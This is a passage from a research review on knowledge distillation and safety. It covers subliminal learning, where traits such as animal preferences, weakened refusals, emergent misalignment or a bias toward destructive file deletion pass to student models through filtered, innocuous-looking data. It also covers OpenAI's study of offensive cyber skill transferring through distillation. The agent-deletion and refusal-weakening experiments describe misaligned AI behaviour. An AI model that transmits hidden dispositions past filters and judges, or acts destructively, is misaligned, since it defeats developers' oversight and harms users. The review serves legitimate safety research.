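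The last term in the bound raises a concern about truthfulness. Glukhov and colleagues observe that a mechanism may be more useful if its replies make adversaries more confident of permitted conclusions, but their definition of leakage does not require those conclusions to be true. In the example, a model could meet the limit by confidently naming the wrong package, which would mislead the administrator as well as the attacker. A provider that also requires truthfulness must rule out such replies, and will more often have to withhold information instead.

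The theorems are more useful for explaining the trade-off than for setting $t$. To set $t$, a provider would have to list the dangerous questions and the beliefs adversaries might hold, then find the most revealing question anyone could ask, and nobody can do this for a general-purpose language model. The theory does show that better filters on single answers can't remove the trade-off, because some honest users want the same information as the adversary.

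### From reading answers to training on them

An inferential adversary collects answers that bear on a question it already has in mind, but a copier who trains a student may not have any dangerous question in mind. A student that learns from thousands of debugging sessions may become better at finding flaws in programs that none of the sessions mentions, including some flaws that an attacker could use. The leakage formula could still apply if the student's probabilities before and after training replaced the adversary's beliefs, but Glukhov and colleagues do not use it this way.

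Distillation involves too many requests for a strict guarantee to be practical. Suppose the provider in the example used the simple sum to spread its total limit of 0.17 over the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported, and assumed that any of them could be as revealing as the two questions above. It could then answer about one request in 16 million. This is a worst-case calculation, since most requests reveal nothing about any particular danger. But a provider that wants the guarantee has to make that assumption about every request, and no company could sell a service on those terms. The figure also concerns only particular dangerous knowledge; limiting the copying of a model as a whole is a separate problem.

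Experiments suggest that harmless outputs can teach a dangerous skill. In January 2026, Kaunismaa and colleagues reported training a student model on outputs that another model's safeguards allowed. This closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous capability between the student and an unrestricted model.

### OpenAI's study of cyber skills

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, explains that the company's models help users with programming and defensive cybersecurity, and that a student model trained on many such benign outputs "may learn skills that also apply to offensive cybersecurity tasks." The study examines how much of this transfer depends on the reasoning trace.

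The researchers started every training run from the same pretrained student. For the baseline, the student learned from what users normally see: final responses, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's interactions with tools. For the comparison, it had the teacher's exact reasoning traces. Using the same starting model isolates the value of the hidden text fairly well.

The Japanese press gives the fullest account of the results. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), the teacher, a model in the class of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that September, worked on programming and defensive security tasks. After fine-tuning on the teacher's outputs, both students received a small amount of reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested them at each stage on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in browsers and similar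 software, and on SEC-bench Pro, another cybersecurity test. It also varied the inference budget, which is how much output, in weighted tokens, a student could produce while working on a problem.

| Stage and approximate budget | Test | Visible content (%) | Exact traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 520,000 tokens | ExploitBench | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| Fine-tuning, 520,000 tokens | SEC-bench Pro | 1.5 | 13.3 |
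| Reinforcement learning, 520,000 tokens | ExploitBench | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, 520,000 tokens | SEC-bench Pro | 30.6 | 38.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 16,000 tokens | ExploitBench | 18.0 | 13.6 |

At the largest budget, the student with exact traces scored higher on both tests, both after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. On SEC-bench Pro, the student with visible content reached only 11% of the other student's score after fine-tuning, but 80% after reinforcement learning. On ExploitBench, its score rose from 68% to 73% of the other's, but the gap widened from 6.4 to 9.8 percentage points.

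After reinforcement learning, the weaker student, trained on visible content, scored 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro, more than double what the student trained on exact traces had scored before reinforcement learning. A copier who can do this extra training may therefore get much of the skill without seeing a hidden trace.

At the smaller budget, the student with visible content did better, possibly because exact traces had taught the other student to reason at length and it ran out of tokens before finishing. If so, the traces would help most when the copier can also pay for long runs, as a determined attacker might well do for a valuable target.

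Press accounts differ on how far the advantage extended after reinforcement learning. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that exact traces kept the lead only at the largest amount of computation tested. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, which carries an Indian news agency's report, says the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets", which could mean more than one. The figures in 日本時事新聞 fit both accounts, because they show only that the order on ExploitBench changes somewhere between 16,000 and 520,000 tokens.

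OpenAI concluded that guarding its reasoning traces can limit the transfer of cyber skills, and it reported in the same document that attempts to extract those traces now rarely succeed. The study supports a modest version of that conclusion, because exact traces added offensive skill for one student, one class of teacher and one training procedure when the student had a large budget. It doesn't reliably estimate how much hiding traces would hinder other copiers. OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping its reasoning secret, no outside group has repeated the work, and the press accounts don't mention margins of error or repeated runs. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. OpenAI says it will test other students and training procedures.

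Outside evidence suggests that hiding traces may help less in areas other than cyberattacks. Javaheri and colleagues found that, after reinforcement learning, data easily obtained from current commercial models improved students' reasoning as much as full hidden traces did. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) raised a 4-billion-parameter student from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, using only a closed OpenAI model's visible outputs and reasoning summaries. Neither result concerns cyberattacks, so they don't directly contradict OpenAI's figures.

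OpenAI's comparison also doesn't show how much offensive skill came from the visible content itself, which is what matters when each output is safe. The press accounts don't give the student's scores before any distillation, or the scores of a student that had the same reinforcement learning but no teacher, and both would be needed to tell. If the student with no teacher also scored about 30% on SEC-bench Pro, the visible content would have contributed almost nothing, and the danger would come from the later training. If it scored close to zero, ordinary help with programming and defence would have passed on most of the skill, and hiding the reasoning would have stopped only part of it.

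## How can a student inherit a trait that its training data never mention?

Repairing a program and attacking it require much of the same knowledge, so examples of one can teach the other. But a student can also acquire a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in July 2025 in *Subliminal Learning*, which *Nature* published the following year. In their main experiment, a model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too.

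### The first experiments

The teacher gets its trait from a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the prompt begins "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." The teacher then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the original model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never sees the system prompt. After training, they ask it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

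Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher got its preference from fine-tuning, and when the teacher wrote code or reasoning traces instead of numbers. They found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, they found it for only four animals: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix. Animal preferences are a convenient stand-in for more worrying traits such as misalignment, and later studies measure the transfer of those traits.

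When Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the share of its answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. They used the model's default system prompt for both training and testing. Training on numbers might change a model's favourite animal regardless of the teacher's preference, so Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, count a trait as transferred only if the student shows it more than both the original model and a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait.

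The numbers might refer to the animal in a way that the filter misses. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) gives the example of a cat-loving model that writes more nines because cats supposedly have nine lives. Cloud and colleagues looked for such references by asking other language models to judge the data and by placing the data in a model's prompt, but neither method identified the trait. Shuffling the numbers within each reply largely destroyed the effect. The effect also did not appear when the teacher and student had independent starting points. If the numbers referred to owls in a way that any capable model could recognise, a student from another family should have picked up the trait.

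Cloud and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small image classifier. The network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and a few auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits by training only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random parameters as the teacher and learns only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. It then recognises handwritten digits far better than chance, although it has never seen a digit or a label.

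This can happen because both sets of outputs depend on the same inner layers. Learning the digits changed the teacher's inner layers, which also changed its auxiliary outputs. To match those outputs, the student changes its own inner layers in a similar way. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, found that noise works better than real images. They attribute this to noise activating all of the network's features, whereas real images activate only some.

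### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a student that imitates its teacher on any inputs at all cannot move away from what the teacher learned. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters that both models start from, and $f(x;\theta)$ the outputs of a model with parameters $\theta$ on input $x$. The teacher takes one small gradient step to reduce its own training loss $L_T$, which might measure how strongly it prefers owls:

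$$d = -\eta_T \nabla L_T(\theta_0)$$

Here $\eta_T$ is the size of the step. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A small step changes the teacher's outputs on $x$ by about $Jd$.

The student starts at $\theta_0$ and tries to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. That difference is $Jd$, so its first gradient step is

$$s = \eta_S J^\top J d$$

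To see whether the two steps point the same way, take their inner product:

$$d \cdot s = \eta_S\, d^\top J^\top J d = \eta_S \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step has either a positive component along the teacher's step or none. With many training inputs, the student's step sums one such term per input, so the total can't be negative either. To first order, the student's step changes the teacher's loss by $\nabla L_T \cdot s = -(d \cdot s)/\eta_T$, which is zero or less. The student therefore tends to improve at the teacher's task, whatever inputs it trains on.

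A two-parameter model shows why the shared start matters. Its output is $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$, and $\theta_2$ is the trait. The teacher started at $(0,0)$ and moved to $(0,1)$, so it outputs 1 on the input $(1,1)$. The student trains only on this input. Each gradient step adds the step size times the error (the teacher's output minus the student's) to both parameters, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1.

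| Student's start | Its first output | Error | After one step of size 0.1 | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | +1 | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (2, 0) | 2 | −1 | (1.9, −0.1) | (1.5, −0.5) |

Both students eventually reproduce the teacher's output exactly. The one that shares the teacher's start acquires half of the teacher's trait, while the other moves in the opposite direction. But a different start does not always reverse the trait. A student that starts at $(-3,0)$ has an error of +4 and finishes at $(-1,2)$, with twice the teacher's trait. The theorem applies only to students that share the teacher's start.

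The student's starting parameters matter here because many pairs of parameters fit the training data. If the student were also trained on the teacher's output for $(1,-1)$, which is −1, only the parameters $(0,1)$ would fit both outputs, and every student would acquire the full trait wherever it started.

The theorem also allows the student to learn nothing. If the only training input were $(1,0)$, the trait would not affect the output, and the teacher and a student starting at $(0,0)$ would both output 0. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested something similar by training teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then training students to match only the teachers' answers about handwritten digits. Students with a very narrow classical network made the confusion 41% as often as their teachers. With two small convolutional networks, a type common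 in image recognition, almost none of the confusion passed to the students.

Zhang and Chen also note that the proof covers only the student's first step. After that, the student's derivatives differ from those at the shared start, so later steps may turn away from the teacher's. A teacher that has moved far from the start causes the same problem. In their experiments with auxiliary outputs, the student's accuracy first rose as the teacher moved further away, then fell. Li and colleagues argue that some of the alignment survives over many steps, but their derivation assumes that teacher and student stay close together.

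The theorem also doesn't directly cover the best-known experiment, in which the teacher prefers owls. A system prompt changes the teacher's behaviour without changing its parameters, so $d$ is zero. The student also trains on sampled text, not on the outputs themselves. The proof makes the owl result less mysterious, but it doesn't predict how strong the preference will be or which animal preferences will transfer.

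### Which tokens carry the signal

Zur and colleagues proposed that some number tokens are entangled with animal tokens. A language model has far more tokens than dimensions in its last layer, so raising the score of "owl" also raises the scores of some unrelated tokens, such as "087". A teacher model that prefers owls would write "087" more often, and a student that learned to write "087" would also become more likely to say "owl".

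Schrodi and colleagues removed the entangled tokens, and the effect persisted. They traced it to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different continuations. Suppose that after "345, 210," a cat-loving teacher would most likely write 789 and an owl-loving one 432. Only those positions help distinguish which teacher wrote the list. When they masked the divergence tokens so that the student didn't train on them, most of the transfer disappeared.

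*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) supports this account by a different method, estimating how much each training token influences the student's preference. For most animals, the most influential tokens were largely divergence tokens. Training on the most influential tenth after excluding divergence tokens did not recover the effect. Divergence tokens worked less well in OLMo, another open model family, so they may not explain every case.

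In some models, the frequencies of numbers in the training data can be enough to transmit a trait. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number. They then replaced every number in an unbiased model's lists with one drawn at random from those frequencies. The new lists no longer depended on the prompt or on the order of the numbers, yet they kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in three small Pythia models. In four OLMo models, they kept only 5% to 36%. Cloud and colleagues also kept the numbers but destroyed their order by shuffling them, and this largely removed the effect. The results probably differ because Tang and colleagues used small models without chat training.

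Hadley and Gultepe asked why a preference for an animal changes a model's choice of numbers. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise made the transfer of the preference 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. It should have weakened the transfer if the numbers depended on learned associations, such as the one between cats and nine lives. The result suggests that much of the link between animal and number is an accident of a model's particular weights, which a model with other weights would not share.

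### How numbers can install a preference

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, give the most detailed account of what the student learns. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activity; adding it while the model runs pushes its behaviour towards some trait. Blank and colleagues defined the teacher's steering vector as the teacher's average activity under the trait prompt minus its average activity under a neutral system prompt.

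Removing this vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer, even though the trait prompt remained. Adding the vector to a model without the prompt made its numbers transfer the trait. Fine-tuning gave the student a vector that pointed in much the same direction, and undoing the change along that direction removed more than half of the student's new preference.

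On this account, a steering vector for cats makes the model talk about cats and slightly changes its choice of numbers. The filter removes all the talk about cats but leaves the numbers. The student can reproduce those numbers by learning the same vector, which then makes it talk about cats too. The second parameter in the linear example works the same way, since it affects both the trait and the output that the student copies.

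The account also explains why preferences for some animals fail to transfer. Blank and colleagues measured how well a vector for each of 16 animals changed an untrained model's preference, and this predicted transfer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.75. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the untrained model, and none of these preferences transferred. Transfer between model families would fail because each family represents an animal by a different direction. OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written under the corresponding prompts.

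Hadley and Gultepe found this pattern only when they gave the teacher its trait by adding a steering vector. When they used a system prompt instead, students acquired preferences at least as strong, but their internal changes did not resemble the vector, and training a vector directly on the numbers failed. These results may differ from those of Blank and colleagues partly because the teams obtained their vectors differently. Hadley and Gultepe used prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by an animal, whereas Blank and colleagues used the trait prompt itself. The main experiments also used different models, although both teams tested Llama 3.1. Blank and colleagues accept that a single vector doesn't explain the whole effect.

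It is also unclear whether the student acquires the preference or only becomes more likely to mention the animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier studies used only teachers that favour the animal, so they could not distinguish between these possibilities. Blank and colleagues note that a student trained to prefer cats never names the cat as its *least* favourite animal, which is some evidence for a real preference.

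### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

Most experiments on open models use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ sets the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ scales the result. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million parameters, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000. With so few adjustable parameters, a student may have to reproduce the teacher's number lists through a broad change that also affects its favourite animal. With more, it could learn the lists separately from that preference.

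Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning in open models depends on this restriction. The table shows how often their Qwen student mentioned wolves after training at different ranks. Before training, it mentioned them in 8.9% of answers.

| LoRA rank | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers mentioning wolves (%) | 1.0 | 9.1 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 46.3 | 37.1 | 22.0 | 10.3 |

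The effect rose and then fell as rank increased, and it did not appear under full fine-tuning. The best rank varied with the animal, and the dolphin trait did not transfer at any rank.

The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt. These students trained with Qwen's default prompt, which gives the model's name and maker. When Nief and colleagues tested them with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, wolves appeared in at most 19.9% of answers. For a student trained with the ChatGPT prompt, wolves appeared in 97.9% of answers when it was tested with the same prompt, but in at most 1.0% with the Qwen prompt. Switching on the LoRA matrices only while the model processed the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect for cats and eagles.

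Other results contradict the stronger claim that the effect needs LoRA. Morgulis and Hewitt gave teachers their traits through trained steering vectors, and these traits transferred under full fine-tuning in four open model families. Steering may have produced a stronger signal, because steered teachers transferred their traits much more reliably than prompted ones did. But Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their teachers on questions about the animal instead, and still found transfer under full fine-tuning in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Morgulis and Hewitt also cite Feng (2026), who found the effect at every LoRA rank after adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data for each. The fall at high ranks may therefore come partly from training settings that suit lower ones.

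A similar dispute concerns the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the parameters. Blank and colleagues found transfer only with optimisers such as Adam, which scale the step for each parameter separately. With plain gradient descent, a few parameters with very large gradients obscured the signal. Yet Nief and colleagues, Morgulis and Hewitt, and Tang and colleagues all obtained transfer with it, though Tang and colleagues needed a much higher learning rate than for Adam. Blank and colleagues tried another team's settings for plain gradient descent and could not reproduce that team's result.

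Studies even disagree about which models show the effect. Nief and colleagues saw none in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe, using prompted teachers, raised the 8-billion-parameter version's preference for the target animal to almost 100%.

LoRA is therefore not necessary, but Nief and colleagues are right that the effect is fragile. Failing to find it under one set of conditions is weak evidence that a data set is safe, because the trait might appear with another prompt or learning rate. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether Cloud and colleagues' most consistent results depended on LoRA. People who make cheap copies of models often use LoRA in any case, as Budathoki and colleagues and Jahan and Sun did for their student models.

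### When teacher and student differ

Anyone who copies a closed model has to start from a different model, so transfer between unrelated models matters most for unauthorised distillation. Tang and colleagues studied this transfer by varying one feature at a time: the random weights before pretraining, the order of the pretraining data, the model's size and its architecture. For each pairing, they trained many students with different settings and counted those that preferred the target animal more than every control student did. The last column gives those students' median gain over the controls, in percentage points.

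| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18 | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

All of these shares are well above chance, so transfer between different models does happen, but it is usually weak. There were exceptions, such as a pair of Pythia models with different initial weights and data order, in which the student gained 61.1 points. Swapping teacher and student could also change the result considerably.

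This does not contradict the theorem, which requires teacher and student to begin their further training from the same finished model. Only the first row meets that condition. For the other pairings, the theorem neither guarantees transfer nor rules it out, as with the students that started at $(2,0)$ and $(-3,0)$.

Experiments with lists of numbers may understate how much passes between model families in ordinary use. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions. This may be a different effect from the one in the number experiments, because ordinary prose can contain hints that a filter misses and any model can learn from.

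The strongest form of subliminal learning is therefore a greater risk for a company that distils its own models than for an outsider who trains an open model on Claude's replies. If a developer builds two versions from the same pretrained model and trains the newer one on text from the older one, this meets the theorem's condition exactly.

### Why filters and score-based defences can miss the signal

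A content filter checks whether text mentions or implies something unwanted. Suppose that at some point in a list, an unbiased teacher writes 789 half the time and 432 half the time, while a cat-loving teacher writes 789 in 55% of cases. Both numbers are valid answers to the request, so the filter would remove neither. Over 10,000 such choices, the biased teacher would write 789 about 5,500 times instead of 5,000. That difference of 500 is ten standard deviations, so a statistical test would easily detect it. But whoever runs the test would need the unbiased teacher's output for comparison and would have to know which positions to examine.

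Even then, the test would not reveal what the shift means. Masking divergence tokens requires comparing teachers with different traits, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) observes that this and similar methods work only for someone who already knows which trait to look for. Morgulis and Hewitt had more success using the model itself as a detector. They froze a copy of the original model, trained a single vector on the suspect numbers, and added the vector while the model answered neutral questions. From those answers, another language model could accurately describe the hidden trait. However, their teachers were steered, and Hadley and Gultepe failed to train a vector on a prompted teacher's numbers, so the method may not work for every kind of teacher.

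Some forms of training, such as on-policy distillation, have no teacher text to filter. Tang and colleagues used this method and screened the student's own text for the target animal and related words, but the preference for that animal still transferred. Much of the signal lay in the probabilities that the teacher gave to animal names the student had not written. Removing 43 such tokens from the loss sharply reduced but did not eliminate the transfer. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can pass to a student even when a judge model gives only one score to each of the student's own outputs. A closed model that grades other people's text could in principle transmit a trait this way.

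Designers of defences against copying usually want a student trained on the altered outputs to score badly on a task such as mathematics, but a low score may be poor evidence about a trait unrelated to the task. In the linear model, let the first parameter be skill and the second the trait, and give the teacher one unit of each. The teacher outputs 1 on $(1,0)$, which tests skill alone, and 2 on $(1,1)$. Suppose the provider changes the first output to 0 and leaves the second as it is. A student that fits both outputs ends at $(0,2)$, with no skill and twice the teacher's trait. The example is artificial, but Tang and colleagues similarly found that training a student for longer could strengthen the animal preference while making the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

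Some defences may remove a hidden trait by accident. Hadley and Gultepe note that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the teacher's replies destroyed the signal in earlier experiments, so a provider that rewrites its model's text might disrupt it too. The provider could not tell from a drop in the student's mathematics score whether this had happened. It would have to test the student for the trait itself, so it would need to know what to look for.

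## How much misalignment passes from teacher to student?

Experiments with animal preferences give little idea of how much dangerous behaviour would pass in the same way. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened a teacher's refusals by controlled amounts and measured how much of that weakening passed to its students.

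### The transfer ratio

König and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter chat models Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. In each model, they found the direction of internal activity that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, then subtracted a multiple of it while the model wrote. Larger multiples make the model refuse less. They collected the teacher's replies to the same set of up to 1,000 harmless questions with five different multiples subtracted and with none. They trained a separate student, initially an unaltered copy of the teacher's model, on each set of replies. They then used GPT-4.1 to judge how often each model complied with 100 harmful requests.

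The transfer ratio compares the change in the student with the change in the teacher:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{student of weakened teacher} - \text{student of normal teacher}}{\text{weakened teacher} - \text{normal teacher}}$$

At the greatest strength, the Qwen teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests, up from 4%. Its student complied with 60%, and the normal teacher's student with 6%. The ratio is therefore (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61, so about three-fifths of the increase in compliance passed to the student through replies to harmless questions.

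| Strength | Llama teacher (%) | Qwen teacher (%) | Llama student (%) | Qwen student (%) | Llama ratio | Qwen ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | | |
| 0.10 | 14 | 23 | 1 | 12 | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 59 | 5 | 25 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 83 | 25 | 41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 92 | 33 | 60 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Each model's ratio rises with strength, so transfer is not proportional. In Llama, almost nothing passes until the teacher has lost nearly all its refusals. A Llama teacher that complied with 45% of harmful requests produced a student that complied with 5%, which is hard to distinguish from the normal 2% with only 100 prompts. Part of the rise may occur because a teacher's compliance cannot exceed 100%. Near that limit, further weakening hardly changes the teacher's score but can still change the text it writes.

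The exact ratios are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the Qwen student's 60% is about 50% to 69%. At the greatest strength, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs on the harmful requests were garbled. König and colleagues removed only repetitive or failed replies from the training data. A weakened teacher might give fewer warnings even when it answers a harmless question, and the student could have copied this from the text of those answers.

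### Which behaviour passes, and by what route

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, screened their training data more strictly. They used emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful answers starts to behave badly elsewhere too, to make their teachers misaligned. They trained twelve teachers on bad answers, one for each combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Each teacher then taught a copy of the original model, using 240 prompts on a wide range of subjects.

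A judge model scored every reply from 0 to 100 for alignment (whether it was safe, truthful and helpful) and for coherence. When students learned from a teacher's text, the researchers removed replies that scored below 60 on either scale. In the final test, a reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The table gives the average percentage of misaligned replies across all twelve combinations.

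| Model | Teacher | Student, teacher's text only | Student, text and full probabilities | Student, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 52.1 | 29.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 49.8 | 27.1 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| OLMo 3, 7B | 46.5 | 26.3 | 36.0 | 36.5 |

Students' misalignment depended more on the task than on the subject. One Llama teacher had learned to give bad medical advice. Its student gave misaligned replies to 85.8% of requests for medical advice and 63.5% of requests for financial advice, but to only 18.0% of requests to summarise medical text. There were exceptions, such as the student of a Qwen teacher that had learned bad medical tutoring. This student gave misaligned replies more often on medical advice (74.8%) than on financial tutoring (45.2%). Askin and colleagues suggest that advice and tutoring are closely related because both let a model tell the user what to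 do. A developer who finds that a teacher gives dangerous medical advice should therefore check the student's financial advice too, and may learn little from testing its medical summaries.

The on-policy result matters because the student never trains on anything the teacher wrote. Shang and colleagues' on-policy loss used the teacher's probabilities for several possible tokens at each position, while Askin and colleagues' teachers supplied only the probability of the token the student chose. If the student tells someone with chest pain to "rest", and the teacher gives that word a higher probability than the student did, training makes the student more likely to write it next time. Tang and colleagues had already seen an animal preference pass in on-policy training, but much of their signal was in the probabilities of animal names the student had not written. Askin and colleagues' teachers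 never supplied such probabilities, and harmful behaviour still passed more strongly than it did through the teachers' text.

Filtering the training data is the usual safeguard, but it did not reduce misalignment in on-policy distillation. Askin and colleagues had a judge remove misaligned text from the student's own outputs before the student trained on them. The judge discarded 15% to 20% of the samples, yet the Llama student gave misaligned replies 39.6% of the time with the filter and 39.3% without it. In Shang and colleagues' experiments, on-policy distillation was also the best way to give a student durable refusals. The method seems to transmit whatever disposition the teacher has, so its safety depends on who checked the teacher. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), on-policy training instilled a bias with far fewer samples than training on stored teacher outputs did.

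Askin and colleagues then separated the teacher's influence from that of the data by keeping the teacher the same and replacing the general prompts with school mathematics problems. In a test on four of the twelve combinations, the original Llama model gave misaligned replies 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%. Students that trained on text gave them 57.6% of the time after the general prompts and 25.6% after mathematics, although the mathematics set held more than six times as many replies. Dividing the students' increase over the original model by the teachers' increase gives a rough transfer ratio of 0.66 for the general prompts and 0.25 for mathematics. Askin and colleagues do not calculate this ratio, and it may include some effect of the extra training itself because its baseline is the original model rather than a student with a normal teacher.

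Data that look dangerous can also do little harm. When an aligned teacher supplied its full probabilities on the same answers that had made a Llama student misaligned, the student's misalignment rate fell from 75.3% to 3.3%. The teacher's probabilities affected the student more than the wording of the answers did. This applies only when the student is trained on those probabilities, and a student trained on bad answers alone will learn to give bad answers.

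### An agent that deletes things

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, studied agents that can delete files and close accounts. They fine-tuned a teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on 150 tasks for which deletion was the right response. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing directories or producing reports. A filter with 25 word patterns discarded every plan that mentioned deleting, removing, wiping or anything similar. They trained the student, a fresh copy of the same Llama model, on the remaining plans.

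The test consisted of 100 ambiguous tasks with non-destructive options. For example, an agent dealing with a suspicious file could archive it or flag it for review. The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The student's figure is an average of three training runs that varied widely (8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%).

Some of the increase came from the style of the data. The filtered plans were short and went straight to one action, so a student that copied them would act sooner, regardless of what it had learned about deletion. To measure this effect, Dang and colleagues trained a second teacher on the same tasks, with reversible actions in place of deletion. Its student chose a destructive action in 6.9% of trials. In a more realistic test, agents could investigate first and their commands took effect. The student of the teacher trained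 to delete irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the second teacher's student and 6.4% for the original model.

The filter may have helped transmit the trait. It discarded between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers' plans, so which tasks survived depended on the teacher's bias. A reviewer who checks plans one at a time could approve every one and miss this pattern. Transfer doesn't require heavy filtering, though, because teachers with 14 and 32 billion parameters lost little data and still passed on the bias. Adding a language model to check for destructive intent removed one more plan out of 1,200 and did not reduce transfer.

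Direct instructions worked better. When the task explicitly forbade destruction, the students broke the rule in at most 3% of trials in nearly every condition.

### Why mistakes may pass more readily than knowledge

A teacher also has ordinary faults that nobody planted. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, asked whether students pick up a teacher's mistakes more readily than its correct answers. They measured how much more often each student agreed with the teacher than control models with no useful teacher did, separately for the teacher's correct and incorrect answers. They call the transfer negatively asymmetric if agreement rises more on the incorrect answers.

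They found this pattern in images, audio and text whenever students copied a substantial part of the teacher's behaviour. In a small language model trained on Shakespeare, distillation raised the student's agreement with the teacher by up to 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong and by just over 2 where it was right. In some image experiments, where the teacher had fitted its training data almost perfectly, the students copied very little of the teacher's behaviour, whether right or wrong.

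Their explanation comes from the gradient of the usual loss, which gives weight $1-\alpha$ to the correct label and $\alpha$ to the teacher. For each possible answer $k$, let $z_k$ be the student's logit, $p_k$ and $q_k$ the student's and teacher's probabilities, and $y_k$ equal to 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = (1-\alpha)(p_k - y_k) + \alpha(p_k - q_k)$$

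For a wrong answer this equals $p_k - \alpha q_k$. The student therefore feels a pull towards any wrong answer that the teacher considers likely, and the pull grows with $\alpha$. Setting the gradient to zero shows where training on that example would settle:

$$p_k = (1-\alpha)y_k + \alpha q_k$$

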